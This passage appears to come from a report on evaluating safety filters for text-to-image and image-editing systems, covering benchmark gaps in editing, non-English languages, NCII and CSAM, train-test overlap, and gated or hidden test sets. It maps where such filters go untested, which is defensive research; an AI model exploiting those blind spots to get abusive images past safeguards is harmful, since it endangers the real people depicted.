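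None of the six collections tests image editing, because they contain only text prompts. SafeEditBench includes edited pictures, but it tests how guard models judge them rather than how an editing system responds to a request. hfmlsoc's test set includes editing instructions, but not the photographs they apply to. A filter could therefore score perfectly on every benchmark in this section without being tested on an instruction that is harmless by itself but abusive when applied to a particular picture.

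RevGen has prompts in English and Chinese, and T2I-RiskyPrompt's instructions to GPT-4o specify English. AI Forensics recorded requests in 33 languages, so a detector can score high on both benchmarks without being tested in most of those languages. Translation would help, but it would miss slang and coded terms that exist only in one language. Kim and colleagues' results for Bavarian and Egyptian Arabic suggest that even a test in the standard form of a language can overstate recall.

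Public benchmarks also largely leave out non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). T2ISafety has a category for public figures and T2I-RiskyPrompt has one for politicians, but these test whether a generator can draw a recognisable person, not whether it will make a sexual picture of someone who hasn't consented. They also cover only public figures, while almost all the NCII requests to AI Forensics' editing demo targeted other people. Testers could build a lawful substitute from photographs of consenting adults. That would work for editing systems but not for requests that name a celebrity, because a generator wouldn't be able to draw the volunteers from their names.

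The gap in benchmark coverage is hardest to close for CSAM, for the legal reasons given in the CSAM section. RevGen's grading scale for prompts puts CSAM in the same top grade as explicit adult content, so a good score for sexual content doesn't show how well a system detects CSAM prompts specifically.

Overlap between training and test data is easy to miss because benchmarks reuse one another's prompts. T2I-RiskyPrompt includes rewritten prompts from I2P, and several detectors, including IGD, were trained on I2P. Testing such a detector on T2I-RiskyPrompt would partly test it on reworded training prompts. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't catch these because their wording has changed. RevGen's split by source image is stricter, but another team can copy it only if a dataset records where each prompt came from.

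### Data that can't be published

RevGen's public release includes prompts and labels but no images. The source images came from the internet and may show identifiable people, and the generated ones include pornography and gore. Zhang and colleagues say they will vet applicants for T2I-RiskyPrompt and allow only academic use. Publishing sexual images of a real person would repeat the harm to that person, and publishing child sexual abuse material would be a crime.

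If a benchmark doesn't include the pictures, other researchers can't check whether the judge labelled them correctly. I2P partly solves this by recording the settings that produced each picture, so anyone with the same version of Stable Diffusion can recreate it. That doesn't work for a hosted generator, because its owner may have changed it since the test.

Gated access means giving data only to approved applicants who agree to conditions on storage and use. It would let other teams check the labels while keeping working prompts away from casual misusers. However, an approved user could still leak the data or train a detector on it, and researchers without an institution might struggle to get approval.

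With a hidden test set, developers submit a detector, and the organiser runs it and returns only its recall and false-positive rate. Developers can't train directly on the test data, but repeated submissions can still reveal something about it. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a detector, each with a true recall of 80%, and the hidden set has 100 harmful prompts. If the versions' errors are independent, the best score will be about 87% by luck. The organiser could reduce this effect by limiting the number of submissions and using a larger set.

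A hidden set would also make it easier to keep the benchmark up to date. Each year, the organiser could run the prompts on current generators with safeguards turned off and replace any prompts that no longer produce harmful images. It would need to keep some old prompts, because people still use old generators. It would also need to retest past detectors on the new set so that scores from different years remain comparable.

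Only an organisation with legal authority to hold CSAM could test a classifier on it. The developer would have to hand over the classifier, which is easier for open models than for commercial services that keep theirs secret. If a company refused, the organisation would have to send abuse images to the company's servers, and the law might not allow that.
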